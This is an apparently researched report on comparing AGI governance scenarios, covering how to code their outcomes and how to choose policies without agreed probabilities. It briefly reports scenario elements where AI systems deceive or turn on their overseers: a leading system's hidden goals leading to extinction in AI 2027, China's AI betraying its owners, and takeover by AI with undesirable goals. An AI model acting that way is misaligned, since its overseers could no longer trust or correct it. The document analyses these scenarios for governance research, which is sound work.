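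A capability definition still misses much of what governments care about. The British scenarios "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" have the same score for capability but very different levels of unemployment. The RAND review separates three stages: technical capability, deployment, and the transformation of society. Coders could record a date for each stage, which would show that the two scenarios assume similar capability but differ in how employers use it.

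### Whether there is a transition at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no definition of AGI will identify the moment it arrives, because there is no such moment. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they reject three types of definition. Some define AGI by its effect on the world, such as outperforming people at most valuable work. No laboratory could test for that, since whether an AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Others require humanlike understanding inside the machine, which nobody knows how to observe. The most common type relies on test scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful.

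They also reject the comparison with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had worked, and it changed the world order at once. A company's announcement of AGI would be open to doubt and would not change the world order immediately. If they are right, an agency that waited for AGI before starting work would never know when to start.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their main argument in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. In a passage quoted in a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), they criticise both utopians and pessimists for treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They compare AI with electricity, which transformed the economy over decades. As *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains, a new AI method affects society only after companies have built products from it, people have learned to use them, and organisations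 and laws have adapted. Each stage has its own speed limits. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers could not safely let them learn by crashing. The benefits and dangers come when people deploy a system, so governments have many chances to intervene, however fast the research goes.

The reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), rejects six claims in the essay. It argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals have been slow to buy AI tools that predict sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5%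 of working hours. Both sets of figures can be true, since a doctor who checks one treatment plan a day counts as a user. They show that people can adopt AI without permission, but are little help in predicting how soon it will change an economy.

The AI Futures Project has a better argument about who needs to adopt AI. Its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, so slow adoption by hospitals would not delay an intelligence explosion. A laboratory can start using its own model on the day it is ready. The group also sees no reason for a fixed limit on the speed of learning. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would not need two decades to do it.

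The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that progress will be continuous, but it is not reassured, because a continuous curve can still rise very steeply. They disagree mainly about whether an AI that improves its own design could get past obstacles in the outside world. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to do so, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think better design cannremove these obstacles, though they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

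When asked what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much as it did in 2025. They decline to write scenarios for later years because, they say, such forecasting makes sense only to people who already hold the opposing view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives a better reason, which is that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* predicted the technology with remarkable accuracy but generally got the direction of the social effects wrong, as he has acknowledged. Governance scenarios depend on those social effects. However, by declining to write scenarios, Narayanan and Kapoor also avoid the kind of test Kokotajlo's essay faced.

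### What a shared definition achieved

At a workshop in July 2025, people from the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), followed on 12 November, with a first draft by the researcher Nicholas Carlini. It defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

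With that definition, the five authors agreed on two conditional claims. AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and the world will not be normal if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. All five thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. None would be very surprised if, at the end of that year, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They also agreed on several policies:

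- Developers should report on their safety measures and let independent auditors test their systems.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Governments need their own experts, and should watch for any company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret.

The shared definition removed much of the apparent disagreement, but the two groups still apply it to different events. The AI 2027 group expects a laboratory to build strong AGI by automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of the system together with its surroundings, so they think it can only develop through long use in the real world. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the same contrast. Inspectors in data centres would be well placed to see what the AI 2027 group fears coming, but they might learn little about a change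 spread across thousands of workplaces.

A row for *AI as Normal Technology* in the comparison table would be almost empty because Narayanan and Kapoor think several of the columns are based on the wrong question. The Millennium Project's row also has gaps, but a reader could fill those in from the full scenarios.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is also easy to confuse with "Plateau", the scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* in which AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. But they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep rising quickly. "Augmented Growth" is closer to their view, because people in that scenario stay in charge of AI that could do much of their work.

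### Stories that stop too soon to compare

Outcomes are hard to compare when exercises end in different years, because a scenario can look like a success or a failure depending on when it stops. At the end of 2029, the people in Wood's June scenario have survived a pandemic and a near-war, and campaigners hope that society will finally change course. By 1 January 2036, when his narrator looks back, everyone is dead. In Plan A, the outcome improves with time. Its governments have only begun to control chips in 2030, and in 2035 they are guarding highly capable machines that nobody can prove trustworthy, but they succeed in 2040. British officials who stopped reading at 2030, their own horizon, might see Wood's story as one of recovery and Plan A as an expensive experiment.

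A common end year would help, but every choice has a drawback. A 2030 cut-off would keep nearly all the dated sets but remove most of Plan A. A 2040 cut-off would require the British team to expand its short outlook into ten more years of narrative, and *AI 2027* would have to continue for another decade, including in an ending where almost no people are left.

Even then, the same year can fall at different stages of AI development. In *AI 2027*, AI does research better than any person from September 2027, more than three years before the end of 2030. In the British "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task from 2029, so officials see at most two years of the consequences by then. This may be one reason why the leading system's hidden goals lead to extinction in *AI 2027* but remain only a danger in "Take-Off". Coders could compare the two stories a fixed time after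 AI reaches the same capability, such as tripling the speed of research. That method would exclude "Plateau" if its AI never reached that capability, so they would also need to compare the stories by calendar year.

A near horizon can also exclude AGI altogether. In the joint statement, the median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Thomas Larsen and 2035 for Eli Lifland, all later than the dates they gave when they published *AI 2027*. The survey's median date for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047, which is later than the end of every dated set in the table.

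### Warnings, explorations and recommendations

Writers choose endings to suit their purpose. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of scenarios about AI and the news, lists predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios. A warning is often exploratory in form, but its author has decided that things will go badly. Wood hoped that all but one of his February stories would be "self-blocking prophecies". Exploratory scenarios are also chosen by rules. The British experts voted for a varied set, and the Centre for Future Generations excluded harmless open models.

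It is therefore a mistake to count endings as if they were observations. Wood's five stories, the two endings of *AI 2027*, Plan A and the five British scenarios make 13 endings, of which five (38%) are catastrophes. Leaving out Wood's stories, most of which are warnings, lowers the share to one in eight (12.5%) without any change in the risk to humanity.

Coders could record the purpose of each scenario and compare warnings only with other warnings. This would prevent the worst errors but leave very few scenarios in each group. Asking writers for a second ending would add more scenarios. *AI 2027* already has two endings, which diverge at one committee vote, so readers can debate whether that vote would make such a difference. A second ending for Plan A would start from the same deal and follow its collapse.

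### Institutions that were there from the start

If a scenario assumes that an institution exists, a good outcome may suggest that the institution would be useful, but it isn't evidence of whether anyone could create it. MIRI's agreement is the clearest example, because the halt begins with countries that have already signed. Plan A is a mixed case, because it explains why China consents but assumes that the United States does.

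Outcomes would be easier to compare if analysts coded starting conditions separately from them and recorded what led to each institution. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which contains MIRI's four scenarios, is a useful model. For each strategy, it covers the preconditions that would make the strategy viable, the main difficulties, and what a successful end would look like. A single score for each scenario would hide the fact that a strategy could have an attractive end but preconditions that nobody knows how to meet.

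Coders who read only the narrative can still mistake an assumed institution for a result of events. In "Augmented Growth", accidents lead to shared safety standards among allies, but the British team first chose a combination of outcomes that included high cooperation, then wrote a history to fit it. The Centre for Future Generations did the same with its "Diplomacy" scenarios. According to its methodology, a public backlash would make a multilateral agreement more likely, but the staff dropped backlash from the core parameters because it was too far back in the chain of causes. They kept the agreement as a yes-or-no parameter, and the narrative includes an AI disaster called the Nova Breach. Coders should read the method before the story and mark such an institution as assumed, even if the plot explains it well.

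### Coding two cases of central control

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* and Plan A are a good test for coding outcomes, because the same group wrote both and both end with superintelligence under tight control. Two people independently labelling each as "central" or "not central" would probably agree about the slowdown ending, in which one American company has half the world's AI computing power. They could easily disagree about Plan A. One might call it central because two governments control the supply of chips and set the limit on capability, while the other might call it not central because Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek are all still training and selling AI.

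Researchers can classify the same real incidents differently. In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), two researchers sorted reports of AI incidents and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement expected by chance. Their agreement averaged 0.94 across all variables but was only 0.43 for AI in recruitment, because one researcher had filed dismissals decided by AI under recruitment and the other had filed them under the supervision of workers. The published results follow the first author's choices.

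Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. If the two coders label ten endings, disagree on two, and use "central" for 12 of their 20 labels, the observed disagreement is 0.2. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the 20 differ, which is (2 × 12 × 8) / (20 × 19), or about 0.51. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2 / 0.51, or about 0.6. It is lower than the coders' 80% agreement because much of that agreement could have occurred by chance.

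More practice would not help these coders much, because the category combines several questions. When they answer each question separately, most of the answers are facts about the plot.

| Question | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the most capable AI? | OpenBrain, with computing power taken from its rivals | Several companies, in monitored data centres |
| Who decides how far it may go? | A committee of 10 to 20 American officials and executives | The American and Chinese governments jointly |
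| What keeps them in control? | A larger share of computing power and an AI that follows orders | Licensed chips and inspectors from both sides |
| What happens to China? | Its own AI betrays it, and a coup follows | It has an equal part in the controls |
| What can other countries do? | They come under a world government that America controls | They get access to AI but little say in the rules |
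| Who controls superintelligence at the end? | The committee | Human leaders set policy, and AIs have the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons |

The label "central" covers both the agreement in Plan A and the project in *AI 2027*, although the two would be rivals in practice. A Chinese diplomat might sign the agreement but would have every reason to sabotage the project. A planner who used only that label could report that central control had succeeded twice. The dozen sets in the table contain too few endings to fill many categories, so the finer coding is good enough for finding disagreements between scenarios but not for statistics about them.

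### Scores on common axes

The six British axes come closest to a common scale, and they work fairly well for capability but badly for cooperation between governments. Plan A, with its joint control of chips, goes beyond the top score of 5, which still allows for military rivalry. The slowdown ending could score a 5 because the world finishes at peace under one government, or a 1 because America wins by turning China's AI against its owners.

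A precise yes-or-no question, such as the Centre for Future Generations' test for a multilateral agreement, is easier to apply. The treaty in the slowdown ending has two parties instead of the required 20, so it would fail the test, at least until the world government forms. Two coders would rarely disagree about the result, but it wouldn't show whether the treaty was fair or who had cheated.

The Centre also estimated the largest training run in each year of its stories to make them easier to compare. It assumed that computing power would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year in "Plateau" and 3.5 in "Take-off", with both rates falling over time. *AI 2027* uses a factor of 3.4 for the leading company. The last two figures are close but not independent, because the Centre usually treated the computing forecasts in *AI 2027* as an upper limit, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who advised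 it.

### Published comparisons

Researchers have compared visions of AI's future, but mostly to answer other questions. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the views of MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen, and DAIR, a research institute that works with communities affected by AI. It uses common dimensions, such as the future each wants, and draws out the implications for governance. MIRI fears extinction and wants strict limits and global coordination, while Andreessen expects AI to drive growth and thinks governments should not restrain it. DAIR shares neither the fear nor the enthusiasm and thinks communities can reshape AI or refuse it. The study explains why the three would reject one another's institutions. It cannot show whose institution would be ready in time, because it compares outlooks rather than dated sequences of events.

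*How plausible are AI takeover scenarios* introduces two posts, co-written with Sam Clarke, that compare takeover stories by their assumptions. The posts define a takeover as a future in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions. The race ending of *AI 2027* fits that definition. Everyone also dies in Wood's June story, but it doesn't fit because the immediate cause is a war between countries. A comparison limited to takeovers would therefore leave out Wood's story, which is one of the clearest warnings about governance.

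*Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) is a systematic review of how researchers use scenarios to study new technologies. For each study, the reviewers coded who wrote the scenarios and by what method, who evaluated them, what they contained, what they were for, and how much other people took part. They found that researchers use several names for much the same method and sometimes use one name for different methods. The review's codes would usefully add to the six facts, especially the code for evaluators, since the Millennium Project has not named its peer reviewers.

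Futurists also have an existing scheme for classifying scenarios, Jim Dator's four types of future, which *The Workflow as Medium* (2025) uses. The types are growth, collapse, discipline (control in the face of scarcity) and transformation (a fundamental change in values). The race ending of *AI 2027* is clearly a collapse. Plan A starts with something like discipline and then has economic growth above 100% a year, so its type depends on which part of the scenario is classified. The four types also don't distinguish scenarios by who is in control.

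None of these studies lines up the exercises in the table on all six facts. The RAND review comes closest on definitions, but it is mainly about forecasts, is by its own account not systematic, and consists largely of text that language models drafted and researchers checked. It found that different definitions cause only some of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Better coding would show where two scenario writers disagree but might not resolve the disagreement.

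*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) has the most systematic design, and it avoids many of these problems by choosing its axes before collecting any scenarios. It divides crises into four classes. Each class has eight scenarios, one for each combination of three yes-or-no axes, such as whether the harm was intended. If several candidates fit the same combination, the most severe one is used. Planners then rate a fixed list of government capabilities against every scenario and apply a decision rule to find the priorities.

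They also tried language models as additional raters, in preparation for a larger survey of experts. Using models is an easy way to find categories that raters interpret differently, but agreement among models would be weaker evidence than the same agreement between two people who had worked separately.

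## Choosing between governance models without agreed probabilities

A government has to decide which arrangement for AGI to support before it knows which scenario will happen. It might want a UN agency if AGI is twenty years away and a quick deal between the United States and China if AGI is three years away. Probabilities for the two scenarios would largely settle the choice, but most sets of AGI scenarios do not give any.

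### Why writers leave probabilities out

Some people doubt that a unique event has a probability at all. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) cites John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among the sceptics. The usual reply is that every event is unique in some way, so a probability estimate depends on which past events the forecaster treats as similar. For a treaty on AGI, one forecaster might count arms-control treaties and another trade agreements, and their estimates would be far apart. Scenario planners can avoid this argument because they do not claim to predict, as *Comparing Political Futures*, a paper on scenarios in area studies, points out.

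Assigning probabilities to scenarios is also technically difficult, because the probabilities of several outcomes add up to 100% only if the outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility. Scenarios usually do neither, according to training slides from Treasurers Roundtable (2021). If the British team had given each of its five scenarios a 20% chance, it would have implied that nothing else could happen by 2030, not even a mixture of two of them.

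Probabilities are also hard to include in a story. The AI Futures Project finds it awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability", because the next paragraph has to follow one path or the other. Without the numbers, readers cannot tell which steps the writers are confident about. Some planners also worry that officials who see one scenario marked as the most likely may prepare only for that one.

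The case for adding probabilities is that few policies work in every scenario. Convergence Analysis argues that if a policy succeeds in some scenarios and fails in others, somebody has to judge which group is likelier. An official who chooses without giving numbers has still made that judgement, but colleagues cannot see or challenge it. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) want planners to combine scenarios with estimates of their likelihood. Their example is a set of four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from triumph to implosion. A strategist who has to prepare equally for all four may find it almost impossible to act.

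Experts disagree too much about AGI for a single agreed probability to mean much, but a planner can still ask them for a range. The planner can also ask about broad outcomes instead of whole scenarios, since a twenty-page narrative will almost certainly be wrong in some detail. "No binding agreement between the United States and China by 2035" is a good subject for an estimate because it will turn out to be either true or false.

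### How detail misleads

Suppose a story about a successful AGI treaty has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With 90% for each step it would be 35%, and with 95% it would be 60%, so small errors in estimating the steps greatly change the result. The chance of a successful treaty could be higher than the chance of this exact story, because governments might reach one by another route.

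People often find a story more believable as the writer adds steps. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that, in 1983, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because every case of invasion and suspension is also a case of suspension.

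The same forecasters gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% to the same fall accompanied by a dramatic rise in oil prices. In a parallel study, 245 Canadian students gave 2.2% to a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. Although nobody saw both versions of a question, and so no individual contradicted themselves, the more detailed version received the higher estimate in every pair, by more than chance would usually produce.

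Tversky and Kahneman think the causal link between the events misleads people. Someone who reads about an invasion of Poland asks how likely a diplomatic break would be after an invasion, and that higher figure raises their estimate for both events together. In another experiment that supports this, 58% of students wrongly said a man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack at all. When the person over 55 was a different, unrelated man, so that age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, the share fell to 29%.

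AGI scenarios contain many such combinations. A reader may well think the accident and treaty in RAND's "The Corked Bottle" are together more likely than a treaty alone, because the accident explains why rivals would sign.

Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios make plans look more likely to succeed than they are. It is easy to write down the one sequence of likely steps through which a plan succeeds, but the plan can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. In the ten-step treaty story, no single step is likely to fail, yet the chance that at least one does is 89%. They still consider scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, and object only to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. Panels can reduce the error by asking for frequencies, such as how many of 100 worlds like this one have a treaty and how many have an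 accident followed by a treaty.

### Whether scenario exercises improve judgement

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring experts' political forecasts, ran scenario exercises in which he asked experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, because each possibility had come to seem more likely as the experts thought about it (Econlib 2006, summarising Tetlock's book).

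Dividing every figure by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, turning a 40% estimate into 25%, but this would correct the estimates only if every outcome had been inflated in the same proportion. The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Open-minded specialists in the subject, whom Tetlock calls "foxes", were the worst affected, although they are normally the better forecasters. "Hedgehogs", who explain everything by one big theory, avoided the mistake because they dismissed the odd possibilities.

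Canada did not break up, however, so any method that makes people take change more seriously would have done badly on that question. In a decade of upheaval, the same exercise might have helped. Two topics are too few to show whether such exercises help more often than they hurt, and nobody knows whether AI will bring a decade of upheaval.

A larger experiment had a better result for scenarios. In a forecasting tournament run for the American intelligence agencies, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned people to scenario training, probability training or no training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). Each training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. Probability training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened and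 to average several estimates.

The tournament scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the estimate and the result for each possible outcome, then adding the squares. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not, so lower is better. The table gives average first-year scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

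| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In teams, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Overall, forecasters with probability training did best, followed by those with scenario training and then those with no training. In these groups, scenario training helped most in the first week, when forecasters had the least information, and made no difference in the middle weeks.

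The course also warned people not to predict too much change and not to let the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%. Tetlock's experts had made these mistakes, so the warnings may have helped as much as the imagining did. The questions were also much easier than questions about AGI. They stayed open for 102 days on average, and a typical one was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

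Management researchers have made a similar case for scenario planning. The National Academies' *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise* (2026) cites a 2013 article by Meissner and Wulf on the method's "cognitive benefits", which concerns biases and the quality of decisions. Scenarios could help by making people less sure of themselves. According to Scoblic and Tetlock, when political experts were completely certain that something would happen, it happened only 80% of the time. Such experts would do better with a wider range of estimates, but those who were already cautious might give unlikely events too much weight. A panel on AGI could guard against this by estimating probabilities before and after reading the scenarios, including "none of these" as an option both times.

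### Three rules and an invented choice

Planners who cannot agree on probabilities can still compare policies. The following example is invented, including the scores, which run from 0 to 10. A government is considering three policies:

- Policy A is a network of national inspectors who share their findings.
- Policy B is a deal on AI chips between the United States and China.
- Policy C is a UN agency with its own inspectors, which would take many years to set up.

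It tests them in three scenarios. In "Rush", many developers reach AGI within three years. In "Two leaders", only the United States and China can build it. In "Long road", AGI takes twenty years and most governments cooperate.

The expected value of a policy is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its scenario's weight. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, Policy B gets 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.6. The worst-case rule uses only each policy's lowest score. A policy's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best available score, and the regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. B's largest regret is 7, in "Long road".

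| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in "Rush" | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Score in "Two leaders" | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Score in "Long road" | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Expected value, equal weights | **5.33** | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Expected value, weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 5.2 | **6.6** | 4.6 |
| Expected value, weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 | **7.0** |
| Lowest score | **4** | 3 | 1 |
| Largest regret | **4** | 7 | 5 |

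Policy A ranks first when the scenarios are weighted equally, and it has the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret. It is also the only robust policy if the government accepts a minimum of 4. If the government requires at least 5, no policy meets that minimum in "Rush", and officials should probably look for a fourth policy before debating these three.

The choice still depends on the probabilities. Someone who thinks "Two leaders" has a 60% chance should prefer B, and someone who thinks the same of "Long road" should prefer C. If both accept a 20% chance of "Rush", B has the highest expected value when "Two leaders" has more than about a 43% chance, and C has the highest when it has less. A panel that cannot agree on an exact figure might still agree on whether the chance of "Two leaders" is above or below 43%. Policy A never comes first in this case, though it is only 0.07 points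 behind where B and C tie.

The regret rule also has a drawback, because a policy's regret depends on which other policies are on the list. In the foreign ministry's example at the start of the report, national licensing had a maximum regret of 3 and the chip treaty had 4. Suppose an official adds a third policy that nobody would seriously consider, which scores 9 in "Crowded sprint" and 0 in the other scenarios. Licensing's maximum regret rises to 8 and the chip treaty's to 5, so the minister would now choose the treaty, even though neither policy's scores have changed.

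### Similar stories act as hidden weights

Now suppose the writers add a near-copy of "Two leaders". The same two countries are ahead, but the crisis begins with a cyberattack rather than a blockade, and every policy gets the same score as in the original. With four scenarios weighted equally, the expected values become:

- Policy A: (4 + 5 + 5 + 7) / 4 = 5.25
- Policy B: (3 + 9 + 9 + 3) / 4 = 6.0
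- Policy C: (1 + 4 + 4 + 10) / 4 = 4.75

Policy B now wins because "Two leaders" has gone from a third of the total weight to half, even though nobody has learned anything new about the world. A near-copy of "Long road" would have made C the winner instead, at 6.25. Writers could therefore get the result they wanted by choosing which story to write twice, or skew the result by accident because they found one kind of future more interesting.

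Treating every scenario in a set as equally likely implies probabilities for the conditions they describe. Three of the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios have fast AI progress, so a reader who counts all five equally gives fast progress a 60% chance, although the Centre assigned no likelihoods. Only one of the five British scenarios scores above the midpoint for global cooperation, so a department that averages its results across the set in effect gives a cooperative world a 20% chance.

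Planners can avoid the problem by giving weights to families of scenarios and dividing each weight among the scenarios in the family. If the two versions of "Two leaders" share a third of the weight, A wins again. Planners still have to decide which scenarios belong together, but at least they make that decision openly.

Copies of a scenario do not affect the regret rule or the worst-case rule, since the largest regrets and lowest scores stay the same, but both rules are sensitive to extreme scenarios. Suppose someone adds a scenario in which A scores 2, B scores 8 and C scores 9. A's largest regret rises to 7, and C becomes the regret rule's choice because its largest regret is only 5. The rule gives a future with a one-in-a-million chance as much influence as one with an even chance, so a panel has to decide which futures are too unlikely to include.

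### What the scores have to mean

All these calculations assume that the scores are comparable, which is hard to achieve even with a common coding scheme. Expected value and regret also require equal steps on the scale, so that going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 9 to 10. The steps are clearly not equal if a score below 4 means that humanity permanently loses control of AI. The worst-case rule needs only the order of the scores, which is one reason to prefer it when the lowest scores represent extinction.

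A single score can also hide how much time and money a policy requires. RAND's *Setting Global Defense Strategy in the Face of Uncertainty* recommends that decision-makers see the expected results, costs and risks of alternative strategies side by side. A UN agency and a network of national inspectors might both score 7 in some scenario, even though the agency would take ten years to negotiate and the network would need a modest budget.

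The scenarios must cover the important cases, because no decision rule can account for a future that none of them describes. A policy that looks robust across the RAND scenarios has not been tested against a world in which an international body builds AGI. More scenarios would help only if they differed in ways that changed how well the policies worked. A scenario with a different president, for example, may have the same effect on an inspection agency as one already included.

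People must also agree on what counts as a good outcome. Convergence Analysis points out that even those who care mainly about human survival could disagree, because AI might help people deal with other threats, such as pandemics. The policy that most reduces the danger from AI may therefore not be the one that most reduces the overall danger.

National interests can make a larger difference. In the example, policy B, the deal between the United States and China, scores 9 in "Two leaders". A Brazilian official, whose country would have no vote, might give it 4. Policy B would then score 3, 4 and 3, and policy A would beat it in every scenario. Brazilian and American officials could therefore agree on every probability and still recommend different policies.

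### Conditional forecasts

A forecaster who has no idea when AGI will arrive may still have a useful opinion about what would happen if it arrived soon. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another occurs. For example, a forecaster could estimate how likely it is that the United States or China will withdraw by 2032 if they let each other's inspectors into their data centres before 2029. Some questions in the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied were conditional.

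Conditional forecasts could replace some of the scores in a table. For the "Two leaders" scenario, a panel would estimate the chance that both countries admit a UN agency's inspectors, instead of scoring the agency 4 out of 10. People who disagree about how much weight to give each scenario could then share the rest of the analysis and find out whether they also disagree about how the agency would perform. They would still lack agreed weights, so conditional forecasts would only partly replace agreed probabilities.

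Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. If a forecast depends on two countries admitting inspectors and they never do, nobody can score it. When forecasters give such conditions a 10% chance, they should expect to discard about nine in ten of the questions.

A conditional forecast can mislead a planner about causes. Suppose forecasters think that war is much less likely if a treaty exists. They may believe that the treaty would prevent war, or only that countries sign treaties when relations are already good. A government deciding whether to propose a treaty needs to know which. Organisers of the forecast can get closer to the answer by asking about treaties signed in particular conditions, such as within a year of a military crisis, though very few past cases would fit.

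### Early warning signs

A government can also wait for evidence about which future it is in. At a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), members of Congress and experts from RAND and other organisations discussed what might signal a move towards more general and autonomous AI, and what "no-regrets" actions the US government could take to prepare. In the strict sense used here, an action has no regret only if it is the best choice in every scenario, and even Policy A is not. In practice, the term usually means a cheap action that helps in most futures, such as research on verification.

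A warning sign needs precise wording, or people will see it wherever they expect it. Scoblic and Tetlock suggest wording each question so that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as a threat. They recommend groups of short-term questions that each provide some evidence about which scenario is emerging. The questions should concern the near future because even the best forecasters do little better than chance at three to five years, and they should be varied so that one dramatic event doesn't determine the conclusion.

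The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* contains questions of this kind, with probabilities from professional forecasters at Metaculus. One question is whether the United States or China will have put a neural network into its nuclear command system before 2028, according to public information available in 2038. The ten-year wait allows for secrecy, but the answer may come too late to warn anyone, so officials would have to rely on the forecast itself.

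Signs can move people in the same direction even if they start from different probabilities. In the invented example, suppose every developer outside the United States and China falls more than a year behind. A panel thinks this has a 60% chance of happening in "Two leaders" and a 20% chance in each of the other scenarios. For a planner who began with equal weights, the sign raises the probability of "Two leaders" to

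(1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.2) = 60%,

and leaves 20% each for "Rush" and "Long road". Those are the weights that favour Policy B, so this planner should switch from A. Another planner began with 80% for "Long road" and 10% for each of the others. The same sign raises "Two leaders" to 25% for that planner, but "Long road" still has 67%, and Policy C remains the best choice. One sign brings the two closer together without making them agree, and several would be needed before they chose the same policy.

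Governments may ignore the evidence anyway. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study that found policymakers paid essentially no attention to forecasts from an American intelligence tournament and a similar project. RAND has closed its own forecasting programme, which had several thousand participants, and keeps only an archive. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends adding forecasts to the methods intelligence analysts already use, including scenario planning, rather than replacing those methods. This may give forecasts a better chance of reaching decision-makers.

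The sign must also come early enough. A government could begin with Policy A and switch to Policy B when other developers fall behind, but only if it still has time to set up B. If it has to start building the monitoring equipment before the sign appears, it will pay for part of B even in scenarios where it never adopts B.

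## The scenarios against events up to December 2026

Several AGI scenarios contain dates that have now passed. Events can test a dated claim, such as Wood's claim that the UN would hold a huge assembly on AI in the spring of 2025, or an assumption about how governments behave, such as that the US government will refuse to negotiate with China's. But events cannot refute a scenario that its writers offered only as a possibility. If a planner correctly gives each of ten scenarios a 10% chance, about nine of them will not happen.

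Early events also cannot distinguish between scenarios that start the same way. The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge at a committee vote in October 2027, so nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 is evidence for one over the other. Some of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios also share their early years, and events in those years cannot distinguish between them either.

### Grading the pace of *AI 2027*

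In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, though some individual results were well above or below that figure.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
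| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

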